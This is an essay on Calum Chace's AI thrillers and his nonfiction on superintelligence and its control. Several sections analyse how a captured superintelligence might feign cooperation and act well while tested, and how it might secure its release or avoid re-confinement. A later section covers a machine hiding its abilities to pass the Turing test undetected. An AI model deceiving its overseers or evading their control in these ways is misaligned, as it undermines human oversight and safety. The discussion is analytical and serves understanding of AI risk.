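# Calum Chace's novel "Pandora's Oracle" and the control of a superintelligence

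## "Pandora's Brain" and the uploading of Matt's mind, 2014–2015

*Pandora's Oracle* (2021) is a techno-thriller by the English writer Calum Chace about the years after the first artificial superintelligence appears on Earth. It is the sequel to *Pandora's Brain*, in which a student named Matt dies and his mind continues to run on a computer. At the start of the sequel, a group inside US intelligence has captured that mind. Chace tells readers in *Free review copies of Pandora's Oracle* that they can start with the second book, although Matt and the question of what he has become both come from the first.

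Chace studied philosophy at Oxford, spent thirty years in business as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive, and retired in 2012 to write. He describes science fiction as "philosophy in fancy dress". In a March 2015 essay with that title, he traces the idea to an Oxford tutor who liked to give students thought experiments, such as whether intelligent aliens that reproduce by cloning would understand the difference between parent and child. In Chace's view, philosophers ask questions that scientists would also like to answer but cannot test, so they have to examine their own intuitions, and stories are good at drawing those out. He is fond of the example of the transporter in *Star Trek*. If it beams one man down to two places at once, which of the arrivals keeps the wife, the children and the record collection? *Pandora's Brain* raises the same kind of question with a brain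 scanner instead of a transporter.

The book also had a practical purpose. Chace told Nikola Danaylov, who runs the Singularity Weblog podcast, that nobody can stop AI from coming and that it could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so people should try to influence the outcome. Danaylov reports in *Calum Chace on Pandora's Brain* (2015) that Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* first got Chace thinking about these questions. On his Goodreads author page, Chace names two other influences, the novelist Greg Egan and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

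### The ideas the plot relies on

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. Its makers might not have to design it directly. If they built a machine about as capable as themselves, it could work on improving its own design, and the improved version would be better at that work. The rapid rise in ability that would follow is called an intelligence explosion. It depends on each improvement making the next one easier, or at least not much harder, and people disagree about whether that would hold. They also disagree about how fast the rise would be. A "soft take-off" takes years and leaves time to notice mistakes, while a "hard take-off" may be over in days.

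The control problem is how to keep a superintelligence from acting against people's interests. Its best-known treatment is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), published in the journal *Futures*, describes the book as a study of where AI may be heading and what it could do to human civilisation. Chace's own review, *Book review Superintelligence*, divides the possible answers into confinement, which limits what the system can reach or do, and shaping what it wants. On Chace's reading, Bostrom expects confinement to fail before long, and sees little point in owning such a machine if nobody ever lets it run at full power. Shaping its goals might work, but somebody first has to choose them and then make sure that the instructions stay in force for ever. Chace cannot see why a mind that lives for aeons, and thinks thousands or millions of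 times faster than people do, would go on obeying rules that they wrote when they created it.

Bostrom sees two serious routes to superintelligence. Engineers can write or train a program, as AI companies do, or copy an existing mind. Mind uploading, also known as whole brain emulation, is the second route. A team scans a brain in enough detail to capture its cells and the connections between them, then builds and runs a computer model in which each part affects the others as it did in the living tissue. If this works, the model has the person's memories, habits and character. The scan may well destroy the original brain, and *3. Uploading*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the likely by-product as a litre of greyish-pink goo.

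Uploading Matt's mind assumes that a mind consists in what the brain computes, whatever hardware does the computing, an idea philosophers call substrate independence. Nobody has shown this to be true of consciousness, and Chace's publicity glosses over the problem. The synopsis of *Pandora's Brain* (2014) says that about half of AI researchers expect a conscious AI at or beyond human level by 2050. The figure matches one that Chace takes from Bostrom in his review, but that forecast was about ability: half of the researchers surveyed expected a machine at least equal to people in all cognitive functions by that year. A machine could in principle match people at every task without feeling anything, so the synopsis adds a further claim by calling the AI "conscious".

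### From kidnapping to simulation

Chace's own synopsis is the best guide to the first part of the story. Matt, a shy and resourceful student, discovers that his father, who has recently died, had been doing research that could lead to the first conscious machine. Two groups want to build that machine. A billionaire leads one (an internet billionaire in one version of the synopsis, a Russian one on Chace's website), and the US military backs the other. Both groups notice Matt when he asks questions about his father, and he is kidnapped and caught between them. The story then includes a rescue at sea, several murders and what Chace calls "other filmic action scenes".

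One Audible listener describes characters who fear a conscious machine but race to build one anyway, because they believe somebody else will otherwise build one first and take less care over safeguards. This argument is familiar in AI, and uncomfortable because every competitor can make it about every other. A Goodreads reviewer who otherwise found little AI in the book recalls a brief mention of one safeguard, in which two identical machines check each other. Its obvious weakness is that machines with the same design are likely to share the same faults, and if both have goals their makers don't share, neither has a reason to report the other.

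Chace's synopsis does not reveal Matt's death, but Bill White, a reader on Goodreads, describes the book as the story of a young man who dies and whose brain is scanned into a computer to keep his mind alive. Matt thus becomes the machine that everybody was racing to build. According to the synopsis, he becomes "both the symbol and the victim" of a worldwide struggle over how to approach the technology. The United Nations General Assembly makes a landmark decision, which the synopsis does not specify, and this forces Matt to make a decision that sets off the final twist.

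Several readers report that, in the novel's twist, its world turns out to be a computer simulation. Rich Maneri gives the fullest account on Goodreads, writing that whoever runs the simulation puts Matt back into it as a historical person to avoid having to shut it down. Another reader recalls only that Matt goes back in time. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but each is a single sentence from a reviewer who had no reason to be exact about the plot.

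The idea comes from Bostrom's simulation argument, first published in 2003. In a 2016 reprint, he argues that at least one of three propositions must be true. The first is that species like ours almost always die out before they have the computing power to simulate their ancestors in bulk. The second is that species that get that power have almost no interest in using it this way. If neither holds, simulated people vastly outnumber the original biological ones, and anyone who cannot tell which kind they are should bet on being simulated. The argument doesn't establish which of the three is true. It does require substrate independence, because a simulated ancestor who experiences nothing could not wonder whether they were simulated. The ending of *Pandora's Brain* is therefore less arbitrary than some readers felt, since anyone who accepts that the Matt in the computer is a conscious person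 has already accepted the premise that allows everyone else in the story to be simulated.

### An upload and a designed machine

Making the first superintelligence out of a student changes the control problem. A designed machine has only the goals its makers manage to give it, and nothing else in it will make up for what they forgot. Matt has had a childhood, and he has family and friends whose lives are at stake in the plot. If the scan is accurate, the upload will have his attachment to them along with his memories, without anyone having to specify it. Some people in AI safety want to use this advantage. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a LessWrong dialogue, examines a proposal to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster, partly because a mind of human origin might be easier to trust than a language model.

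*3. Uploading* argues that uploads would not automatically share humanity's aims, or one another's, because human beings don't. This is a good objection, and it raises doubts about how far Matt can be trusted. An ordinary person is safe to live with largely because other people can stop him. An uploaded mind with Matt's temper and blind spots might be able to do much more damage than Matt could in his body, and his affection for his friends and family would not protect anyone else.

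Matt might also change after being uploaded. *Whole brain emulation*, a LessWrong reference page, describes how an upload might run faster than a biological brain, copy itself, and experiment on its own workings with a backup in case the experiment goes wrong. Any of these could make it less like the person who was scanned. Copying can also change which values are common among uploads, even if no single copy changes its mind. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that uploads would keep copying themselves for work until a copy earned no more than it cost to run. In such a world, the values of the most copied minds would come to dominate.

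Chace's complaint about Bostrom also applies to Matt. If a superintelligence can outgrow the rules its makers installed, it might also outgrow the affections it had as a student. Someone who loves his family does have a reason to avoid any change that would make him stop, whereas a mind that doesn't care about its rules treats them only as an obstacle. But people drift away from what they loved when they were young, mostly without deciding to, and Matt would have far longer to drift and far more to learn. Starting from a human being probably improves the odds, but it is hard to see how it could guarantee that those affections last.

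*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grants that a true human emulation would be very helpful, since it could raise its own intelligence and then protect people from more dangerous machines. But it argues that a project that solves between 5 and 95 per cent of the problem would have learned enough about the brain to make AI more capable without having produced a trustworthy person, and that most projects that make any headway would end up in that range. In the novel, by its readers' accounts, the scan succeeds and Matt wakes up as Matt. This lets Chace get to the questions that interest him, but it skips the stage of partial success, which is the post's main concern.

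### Publication and reception

Chace gives 2014 as the publication year of *Pandora's Brain*. Goodreads gives 4 February 2014, and LibraryThing, a cataloguing site, lists a 412-page edition from that year, published by Three Cs. But the copyright notice on Audible's listing of the audiobook is dated 2015, Agenda Bookshop dates the paperback to February 2015, and Apple's bookstore dates the ebook to 14 March 2015. Singularity Weblog ran an essay by Chace the same day, with a note that he had "just published" the novel. Most likely some edition existed in 2014 and the book went on general sale early in 2015. The Goodreads date may be a mistake for February 2015. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the middle of 2014, so the publication dates are too uncertain to justify treating the novel as a reply to it.

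On Goodreads, 239 readers have given *Pandora's Brain* an average of 3.59 stars out of five. More than half, 135, gave it four or five stars, and 33 gave it one or two. Thirty wrote reviews, and at least eight of these reviewers say they received a free copy, usually of the audiobook, in return for an honest opinion. This may have made their reviews slightly more favorable, although one of the eight wrote the harshest review on the page.

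Readers mainly praised the novel's ideas. Danaylov thought it one of the most philosophical science fiction novels he had read in some time. In an endorsement on Chace's website, the novelist William Hertling listed mind uploading, human-level AI and a hard take-off as topics it covers. David Wood, chairman of the London Futurists, expected it to bring debates previously confined to academics and futurist meetings to a much wider public. All three were already part of the communities that discuss these subjects, but Goodreads readers who were new to them also reported learning from the book, and one listener kept stopping the audiobook to note down things to look up.

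It fared worse as a novel. Many readers found the characters flat or hard to tell apart. One gave five stars for the ideas and one for the novel, and settled on three. Of the reviewers who received free copies, the one who disliked it most stopped a little over four hours into the nine-hour recording. He found the discussion of consciousness shallow and the science thin, and complained that the brain mapping came down to "really thin scrapings". He missed the later part of the book, which others liked best. One of them would have given the last third five stars and the rest three. A reader on LibraryThing found the intelligent debate she wanted, but decided that Chace's companion non-fiction book, *Surviving AI*, covered the same subjects without thriller elements such as the yacht and the guns.

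The objection most relevant to the AI in the book comes from a Goodreads reader in 2020, who could not believe how quickly Matt and his family adapt to his new state and grow enthusiastic about it. This affects more than the characterisation, because when the family comes round in a few pages, the story settles whether the thing in the computer is still Matt, and whether the people who love him should treat it as Matt, before the reader can start to worry. Chace enjoyed this sort of puzzle at Oxford.

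Gregg Kellogg, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in June 2016, was reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at the same time and thought the parallels "quite strong". He found the writing inexpert but recommended the book for its ideas. Uploading appealed to him as a way to reach general AI, but he suspected that the fast progress of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, might overtake it. He was right, as the most capable systems of the following decade came from machine learning and not from uploaded minds. He hoped that Chace would get on with "Pandora's Oracle", which came out nearly five years later.

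## "Pandora's Oracle": a captured mind and the people who need it, 2021

When Kellogg asked for the sequel in 2016, Chace had already written one. He had finished a first draft the year after *Pandora's Brain* came out, didn't like it, and left it unread on his computer. He went on to write nonfiction about AI and decided he was probably not a novelist. About a year before he finished the published version, he met a writing coach, who taught him how to structure a novel and then worked through this one with him line by line as he completely rewrote it. Given the complaints about the first book's storytelling, this was probably the right kind of help. Chace doesn't say what was wrong with the old draft or how much of its plot he kept, so the idea of a captured superintelligence could date from either version.

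Three Cs, which had also published the first novel, released the sequel in paperback on 21 February 2021. The paperback has 326 pages, or about 71,600 words, and Chace reads the audiobook. On Babelcube, a website where authors look for translators, he lists Spanish and Portuguese translations. He praises the Portuguese translator, Elizete Maria Gomes da Silva, for "another great translation", so she had presumably worked on one of his earlier books.

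### What happens to Matt

In Chace's fullest synopsis, a group within the US intelligence services captures Matt's uploaded mind "before he can achieve a fraction of his potential" and effectively freezes it. A couple of years later, the same group needs his help against an existential threat, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Matt agrees despite the terrifying risks, but he also has plans of his own.

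According to a shorter synopsis on Chace's website, readers will find out "what really happened to Matt at the end of the first book", which suggests that the ending of *Pandora's Brain* was misleading. That book shows Matt going back into a simulated world, but in the sequel American spies are holding him captive. His capture may be part of the explanation, but Chace's publicity doesn't connect it to the first book's ending.

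The novel opens on an aircraft, in a scene that Chace has published as a sample. Ten minutes into the flight, a scientist is correcting the slides for a meeting when the pilot walks into the cabin. Hiro, who seems to be the scientist's bodyguard, reaches for his gun, and the pilot shoots him in the forehead. The pilot then tells the flight attendant that he doesn't like shooting women, checks that she understands English, and throws her a parachute. The narrator says that Hiro's quick reaction brought his death forward by only a few minutes, so the pilot evidently meant him to die on that flight anyway. The scene doesn't name the scientist or mention Matt or AI.

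One Audible listener recalls a grisly torture section in Chace's audiobook but does not say who tortures whom. Neither the synopses nor this review identifies the existential threat or reveals the ending.

### The captors' decision

Chace's short outline sets up a version of the control problem that is worth working through, whatever he does with it in the novel. The people holding Matt have already succeeded in confining him, and then find that they need him. Discussions of confinement usually start at an earlier point, with people trying to contain a machine that wants to escape.

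The intelligence agency was probably able to capture a superintelligence because it caught Matt early. A newly uploaded mind depends on the computer it runs on, and anyone who controls the building can cut the power. Given time, Matt might have copied himself elsewhere, earned money or made powerful friends, and seizing one computer would no longer have been enough. So the best time to capture him was also when his captors knew least about what he would do with his abilities, because they could have studied him only as the student he used to be.

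"Effectively frozen" could mean that the group stopped the program and stored its state, in which case no time passed for Matt. He would wake up two years later in the middle of his last thought, having had no chance to plan an escape or to suffer. The phrase could also mean that the group left him running with no way to reach the outside world. If uploads are conscious, that is solitary confinement, and for a mind running at a thousand times human speed, two years of it would feel like two thousand. He would have done a great deal of planning by the time he came out, and he might hold a grudge. "Frozen" fits the first reading better, although "effectively" leaves some room for the second.

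A stopped program is about as safe as a superintelligence can be, since it can't deceive its guards or look for flaws in its security, though somebody could still steal the file or order a restart. But a stopped program is also useless, and keeping it stopped doesn't prevent other people from building their own superintelligence, which two groups were racing to do in the first novel.

An outside threat can make releasing Matt safer than leaving him frozen. Suppose the threat will destroy humanity with probability *p* if Matt stays frozen, and with a lower probability *q* if he helps. Suppose also that, if humanity survives the threat, Matt goes on to cause an equally bad disaster with probability *r*. The total risk is then *p* if the group leaves him frozen and *q* + (1 − *q*)*r* if it releases him. Releasing him is safer whenever *r* is smaller than (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

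Some invented numbers show how much this depends on the threat. If the threat has a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity and Matt could halve that, his captors should release him only if the chance that he turns out to be a disaster is below about 1 per cent. If the threat has a 50 per cent chance and Matt could cut it to 10, they should accept a chance of disaster of up to about 44 per cent. The limit rises even though nobody has learned anything new about Matt. A bad enough emergency can therefore justify releasing a mind that nobody has good reason to trust, so anyone who wants Matt released has a motive to exaggerate the emergency.

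The calculation leaves out a good deal, including Matt's claim to freedom. It also treats release as all or nothing, but the captors could wake a copy of Matt on an isolated computer, question it, and go back to the stored version if they disliked the answers. A clever copy, though, might suspect a test and behave well until it was over. And if Matt is a person, switching off the copy may be killing someone.

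How much these precautions would help depends on the threat. If it were an asteroid decades away, engineers could check each step of Matt's plan before carrying it out. Against a hostile superintelligence, a team that stopped to check every step would probably lose, so the captors might have to let Matt act on his own judgement. They might also have to let him become more capable, which they prevented by freezing him.

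### What Matt's agreement is worth

Matt's captors can learn very little about his aims from his agreement to help, because very different aims could lead him to agree. If he cares about humanity, he will want to save it. If he wants power, he will also say yes, because he can't get any while he is frozen. Even if he is indifferent to people, he may need them to keep his computer running.

He also gives it to people who can switch him off. The synopses don't cover what would happen if he refused, but he could reasonably expect them to freeze him again. Most people don't consider a promise to a kidnapper binding, and Matt might not either. The attachments and conscience he had as a student may make him less likely to harm humanity, but they give him no particular reason to obey this group.

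Chace's two synopses differ slightly here. In the shorter one, Matt agrees to help, "but he has his own plans for the future", which reads as a warning. In the longer one, "after all" replaces "but", and the plans look like his reason for agreeing, which would mean he is using the emergency to get out.

That needn't make him a villain. While the threat lasts, Matt and his captors both want to defeat it. Once it is over, they have good reason to freeze him again, as he can foresee. They could promise to let him go, but he can't enforce that promise while they control his computer, and if they gave up control, they couldn't enforce anything he had promised in return. Any sensible prisoner would use the time when his captors need him to make sure they can't lock him up afterwards. From the outside, his preparations would look much like those of a superintelligence getting ready to take over.

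The captors may be no more trustworthy than Matt. They are a group within the intelligence services, and Chace's wording leaves open whether the president, Congress or even their own colleagues know what they have. If Matt is a person, they are holding him prisoner. If he obeyed them perfectly, that would solve the control problem from their point of view, but everyone else would have to worry about a few officials commanding a superintelligence. His escape could be better or worse for the rest of the world than his obedience, depending on what he and his captors intend.

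### The word "oracle"

In writing on AI risk, an oracle is a powerful system whose makers allow it only to answer questions. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contrasts it with a genie, which carries out a command and then waits for another, and with a sovereign, which pursues broad aims in the world on its own initiative. An oracle is attractive because people decide what to do with its answers, and it can't launch a missile or move money itself, whatever its goals.

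A captured superintelligence can still affect the world through the people who listen to it. If they ask how to stop a disaster and receive a plan that no human expert can understand, they must either trust the plan or reject it. Bostrom points out that even an untrustworthy oracle would be useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, as in much of mathematics. A plan for saving humanity is rarely easy to check, since the only full test may be to carry it out. Even an honest oracle would give enormous power to whoever was allowed to question it.

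Even a true answer can do harm. Herodotus tells how Croesus, the king of Lydia, asked the oracle at Delphi whether to attack Persia. The oracle answered that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the war destroyed his own empire.

Chace has reviewed Bostrom's book, so he very likely knew the technical meaning of "oracle" when he chose his title. But he doesn't explain the title in his synopses or his account of writing the novel, and no other source shows that he meant the word in that sense. He may simply have wanted another Greek reference to go with Pandora. Danaylov's interview with Chace covered the Greek mythology behind *Pandora's Brain*, according to the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), but it took place six years before the sequel came out.

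The technical sense of "oracle" would fit the story if Matt's captors only let him answer their questions. In the synopses, though, they need him to help "tackle" the threat, which sounds like a larger job. The myth of Pandora suits the premise better. She opens a jar and lets out the world's evils, which she can't get back, while hope stays inside. Matt's captors do manage to lock up their superintelligence, but then discover that he is also their best hope.

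### Reception

Few people seem to have read the book. On Babelcube, Chace put its sales at roughly 100 when it was newly published, and he doesn't appear to have updated the figure since. On Goodreads, it has 14 ratings, with an average of 3.86 stars out of five. Its predecessor, *Pandora's Brain*, has 239 ratings, and *Surviving AI* and *The Economic Singularity*, his book on the future of jobs, have about 600 each. Nine of the 14 readers gave the sequel four or five stars, four gave it three, and one gave it two. None of them had written a review by March 2026.

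The average is higher than the first novel's 3.59, but this is weak evidence that the writing coach helped. There are so few ratings that the margin of error is about as large as the difference between the two books, and a single one-star rating would bring the sequel down to 3.67. People who disliked the first novel were also less likely to pick up the second.

The Audible listener who mentioned the torture wrote the only reader review that turned up, titled "Missing something". The listener thought the plot made too many leaps of logic and the torture had no real bearing on the story. Audible's British page for the audiobook had no listener reviews in February 2026.

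The publicity relies on one endorsement, from Jeff Pinsker, the chief executive of Amigo Games. He praises the pacing, the characters and Chace's accessible explanations of technology, and he considers the sequel even better than the first book. He had already endorsed *Pandora's Brain* when he was a vice president at the publisher Scholastic. None of the other endorsements on Chace's website mentions the sequel by name.

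Chace still promotes both books. His biography on the London Futurists podcast, which he hosts with Wood, calls them "a pair of techno-thrillers about the first superintelligence". But when the crime writer Peter James came on to discuss mind uploading, the subject of his novel *Host*, the published list of topics included *Pandora's Brain* and not *Pandora's Oracle*.

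## Chace's nonfiction on superintelligence, 2015–2026

Chace wrote *Surviving AI*, published in September 2015, after somebody told him that his first novel was really "a nonfiction book dressed up as a novel". He tells this story in *From Peak Horse to Peak Human*, a July 2025 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute. The four parts of *Surviving AI* cover the narrow AI of the time, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do any mental task a person can), superintelligence, and "Friendly AI", meaning a superintelligence that is reliably good for people.

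In February 2016 Chace discussed *Surviving AI* with Danaylov as a companion to *Pandora's Brain*, in *Calum Chace on Surviving AI*. The ebook and audiobook are now in a third edition, which Chace updated extensively in 2020, so he was probably working on it around the time he rewrote *Pandora's Oracle*.

### The argument of "Surviving AI"

Chace asks whether people can build an AGI, when, and whether it will be safe. Derek Sivers's notes on *Surviving AI* give Chace's answer to the first question as "probably, as long as we don't go extinct first". Evolution has already produced general intelligence in the human brain, and engineers may be able to improve on its slow and wasteful process. In November 2015 Chace told Sophie Roell, in *The best books on Artificial Intelligence*, that AGI might be four to eight decades away and that Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 was too optimistic.

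Chace expects superintelligence to follow AGI quickly. In a passage from *Surviving AI* quoted by a Goodreads reader, he sees "no compelling reason" why a machine would stop improving itself once it was ten, a hundred or a million times as intelligent as people. Sceptics would reply that improvements might get harder to make.

Sivers's notes also include a calculation that an emulated brain could run two million times faster than a living one, because signals travel at about 100 metres per second along nerves and about 200 million through computers. The division is correct, but the speed of an emulation also depends on how much computing it needs. Chace told Roell that each neuron is like a little computer in itself, and cited an estimate of 10²¹ operations per second for the whole brain. That is about 12 billion operations per second for each of its 85 billion neurons. A machine that could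 perform only 10²¹ operations per second would run the emulation at ordinary human speed, however fast its signals travelled.

Chace thinks superintelligence will probably be very good or very bad for people. A friendly one could end poverty and perhaps ageing and death. But a superintelligence could be dangerous without hating anybody, because people can survive only in a narrow range of conditions and it might change those conditions for reasons of its own. He likes Bostrom's deliberately absurd example of an AI that sets out to make as many paperclips as possible and turns people, then planets, into paperclips.

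These examples show how much is at stake, but they don't rule out an outcome in between, such as a superintelligence that takes most of the world's resources and leaves people to get by on the rest. One Goodreads reviewer made a similar complaint, arguing that human creations tend to be as messy as their makers.

### Why Chace doubts that people can stop it or control it

Chace argues that competition makes AI impossible to stop. Better AI helps a company, a government or an army to win, so any that held back would risk losing to its rivals. In *The Four Cs*, a 2023 article, he grants that a moratorium might be possible in the West and China, which do almost all the advanced work. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and eventually Russia, North Korea, the Mafia or an errant billionaire could do the work instead.

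Gus Docker, who interviewed Chace for the Future of Life Institute, objected that governments have cooperated on nuclear weapons and on some emissions. Chace replied that only a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would persuade them to stop AI, and that some people would carry on even then. He thought countries might enforce a ban for four or five years by threatening to bomb large data centres, but expected the necessary computers to be too easy to hide after that. This is a better argument against a permanent halt than against a temporary one, because five years is a long time in AI and researchers could spend it working on safety.

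In a passage of *Surviving AI* that another Goodreads reader quotes, Chace suggests that people could wait for a "Sputnik moment", when AGI was clearly getting close, and halt the research then if Friendly AI wasn't ready. A different reviewer reports that he thinks a ban would fail, so he may have raised the idea only to reject it.

The book contains a good reason to doubt that the warning would come. In the Turing test, judges hold a typed conversation with a machine and try to tell whether it is human. Chace writes that any machine smart enough to pass "would be smart enough not to", because it would hide until it was safe. Less capable machines built before it might not be able to hide, though, and could provide the warning.

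Chace has little faith in confining a superintelligence. Sivers's notes compare a fight between people and a mature superintelligence with internet access to one between the Amish and the US Army. The comparison doesn't cover a superintelligence that is still developing or has no internet access. In *The Four Cs*, Chace asks how an ant could control a human. But the makers of a superintelligence would have at least some influence over its aims, while ants had no part in making humans or choosing what they want.

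Giving a superintelligence good aims has problems too. If its makers told it to improve human wellbeing, it would have to decide what that meant, and people disagree about this with one another and often with themselves. If they told it to make everyone happy, it might shut people in boxes, feed them through tubes and stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains for ever. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would not work either, because a robot that had to work out every consequence of an action, however distant, would never finish calculating and so never act. Chace argues in his review of Bostrom that even good instructions might not last.

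In 2015 Chace still supported work on Friendly AI. He told Roell that the outcome would depend largely on people, who had "quite a lot of time" to find the answers.

### The two singularities

Chace calls the 21st century "the century of two singularities". He borrows the word from physics and mathematics, where it means a point at which the normal rules break down. The technological singularity is the arrival of superintelligence. The economic singularity comes when machines can do everything people do for money, and do it better, faster and more cheaply. *The Economic Singularity* (2016) covers the second, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Two Singularities* (2018) covers both.

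Economists often reply that there is no fixed amount of work, so automation creates new jobs as it removes old ones. Chace agrees about the new jobs, but sees no rule that people must do them. His favourite precedent is the horse. America had 21.5 million working horses in 1915, and today has about 2 million horses altogether.

He told Docker that he had never heard a sensible reply to this. Economists have one, called comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, there may not be enough of them to do everything, and it can then make economic sense to leave some of the work to people. But, roughly as with horses, nothing guarantees that this work will pay enough to live on.

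Unlike horses, people can at least vote for a share of the wealth the machines create. Chace thinks a universal basic income would be too meagre for such a rich society, and would prefer a "universal generous income". He has outlined a system he calls fully automated luxury capitalism, but admits he doesn't know how it would distribute the money. He told Roell that without a solution, the people who owned the machines could use them to enhance their minds and bodies until they were almost a separate species.

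Chace goes "round in circles" about which singularity will come first, but usually expects the economic one. A machine could take over paid work without being superintelligent, and the two singularities might be anything from five minutes to ten years apart. The novels dramatise the technological singularity and seem to put it first. *Pandora's Brain* is set in the very near future, and Chace's synopses of the two books don't mention mass unemployment.

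### From Friendly AI to hoping for consent

By 2023 Chace had become less hopeful that people would decide the outcome. *The Four Cs* describes four possible futures. People could cease developing advanced AI or learn to control it. If they do neither, the machines will decide, and the result will be catastrophe or consent. Consent means that a superintelligence finds people harmless and worth having around, and perhaps helps them. Chace called both a permanent halt and permanent control "implausible".

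He and Wood debated the first two futures in *The 4 Cs of Superintelligence* (2023), an episode of their London Futurists podcast, and the other two in a follow-up, *Catastrophe and consent*. The second episode's topic list includes a reason to keep working on a "moonshot solution" for control, but the list doesn't show which host gave it. The podcast has run to more than 130 episodes, and its guests include Otto Barten, who argued for a conditional AI safety treaty. Chace doesn't necessarily share his guests' views, and in 2025 he told Docker that stopping AI and controlling it for ever were both impossible.

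Chace still called himself an optimist. He expects a superintelligence to make itself invulnerable before it reveals itself. People would then pose no threat to it, and it would have no reason to kill them. It would also have the rest of the universe to use. He can think of exceptions, such as a machine that wants to stop people from building a rival, but considers them unlikely.

This works better for a superintelligence that fears people than for one that is indifferent to them. In *The Four Cs*, Chace imagines a machine that removes the oxygen from the atmosphere because doing so suits its plans. Such a machine wouldn't need to feel threatened, and the availability of distant planets wouldn't protect people if it wanted to start with Earth.

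### Consciousness as a source of safety

Chace told Docker that until recently he had thought nobody could influence which of the two futures came about, but he now thought that making the machines conscious might help. He took the idea from Joscha Bach, the AI researcher who founded the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. A conscious superintelligence would know suffering and joy from its own experience, and so might treat people better. In an article on machine consciousness, Chace writes that an unconscious one would understand these feelings only in "an abstract, academic way".

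But understanding suffering is different from caring about it. A torturer understands it, and most people who eat pigs believe that pigs can feel pain. Chace points out that when people see that a dog is conscious, they want to protect it. But people have also spent thousands of years breeding dogs to be good company. Chace concedes that a conscious superintelligence might despise people even more.

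The plan also creates new potential victims. Chace uses Bostrom's term "mind crime" for imprisoning, hurting or killing minds that exist only in computers, and fears it could become the worst atrocity people ever commit. If a superintelligence is conscious, confining it may be a mind crime. He therefore wants a public debate before anyone builds a conscious machine.

This is part of the work of Conscium, a company Chace co-founded and where he is chief marketing officer. Its researchers want to find out whether consciousness can arise in simple AI agents that have to balance many conflicting goals. Chace says that selling conscious AIs would be slavery, so the company instead makes its money by testing ordinary AI agents for the businesses that use them, a service it sells as Verifyax.

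The tests described in the interview start with questions about what an agent knows, then check whether it can choose and use the right tools. The hardest tests put the agent in a simulated workplace, where it might have to manage the launch of a new drink. The tests could catch an agent that buys 500 plane tickets instead of one, but they would be much less useful against a superintelligence that recognised it was being tested.

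Testing for consciousness is harder still. Chace suggests that if a machine could convince a panel of experts over several days of conversation, people would have to accept that it was conscious. But language models learn from vast amounts of human writing about feelings, so they might convince the panel without having any feelings themselves. He would prefer a test based on agreed physical or computational signs of consciousness, which Conscium hopes to develop.

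One of the company's advisers, the neuroscientist Anil Seth, doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of living things, and that trying to create it in AI is a bad idea. If he is right, an uploaded mind like Matt's would probably feel nothing, and Chace's hope for a superintelligence with empathy would fail for the same reason.

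In September 2026 Chace and Ted Lappas published an edited collection, *Perspectives on Machine Consciousness*. According to the publisher's description, a superintelligence's effect on humanity may depend significantly on whether it is conscious. Later that month, in *Episode 4* of the Save the World podcast, Chace and Jay Friedenberg discussed whether a conscious being has to be alive, have a body or grow up. The question applies to Matt, who met all three conditions only before the scan.

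### The novels and the nonfiction

The LibraryThing reader who preferred *Surviving AI* to *Pandora's Brain* complained that the two books cover their topics "in the exact same words". The subjects overlap, but Chace's stories and nonfiction differ on several points.

In Chace's novels, uploading produces the first superintelligence. In his nonfiction, he treats copying a brain as one possible route to superintelligence, and a harder one than researchers had expected. He more often expects uploading to come after superintelligence. He told Roell that a superintelligence might work out how to upload minds, and in *The Four Cs* he hopes that people will upload themselves to merge with one.

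In the novels, Chace also pays more attention to who has the machine. A billionaire and the US military compete to build it, and a group of spies later captures it. When he writes about control in his nonfiction, he usually asks whether "we" can control a superintelligence, as if humanity were a single group. He does worry in his economic writing about a small group owning the machines. Wood goes further in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), arguing that the few people who control systems close to AGI deserve as much attention as the machines do.

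Matt's consciousness is central to both novels, whereas Chace told Roell in 2015 that an AGI might not be conscious. By 2025 he had come to hope for a conscious machine, somewhat like Matt. But unlike Matt, such a machine might not have a human past or people it loves.

The novels and the nonfiction are easier to reconcile on confinement. Chace doubts that people can control a superintelligence for ever. Matt's captors catch him before he can develop, hold him for only a couple of years, and then let him out because they need him. Chace's comparison with ants explains why guards might be too weak to hold a superintelligence, but not why they might choose to release it.

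In the first novel, *Pandora's Brain*, the UN General Assembly makes a landmark decision about AI. Chace has found real governments less active. In 2025 he complained to Docker that no politician was taking the subject seriously, although Rishi Sunak had come close.

By December 2026 the novels' route to superintelligence, uploading a human mind, looked wrong. Nobody has uploaded one, and the strongest AI systems are trained models built by companies. *Surviving AI* came closer by identifying deep learning, the method behind these models, as the most successful form of machine learning. A company can also run many copies of a model at once, which makes the model harder to capture than a single uploaded student. The novels' uncertainty about machine minds has held up better. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) finds confident claims that AI is or isn't conscious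 equally dubious.

A novel has to follow one version of events, so it can't weigh the alternatives as *Surviving AI* does, and a reader may mistake a vivid outcome for a likely one. But it can show the fears and ambitions of the people around the machine, who have to make decisions before they know enough.

Chace told Roell that he would love to write about the life of a superintelligent creature, but couldn't because he isn't superintelligent. He said an ant probably couldn't write a book about the inner life of a human. Chace avoids some of this difficulty by writing about an uploaded student, Matt, whose thoughts a novelist can imagine at first. He also freezes Matt early in the sequel, which delays the point at which Chace could no longer imagine those thoughts.
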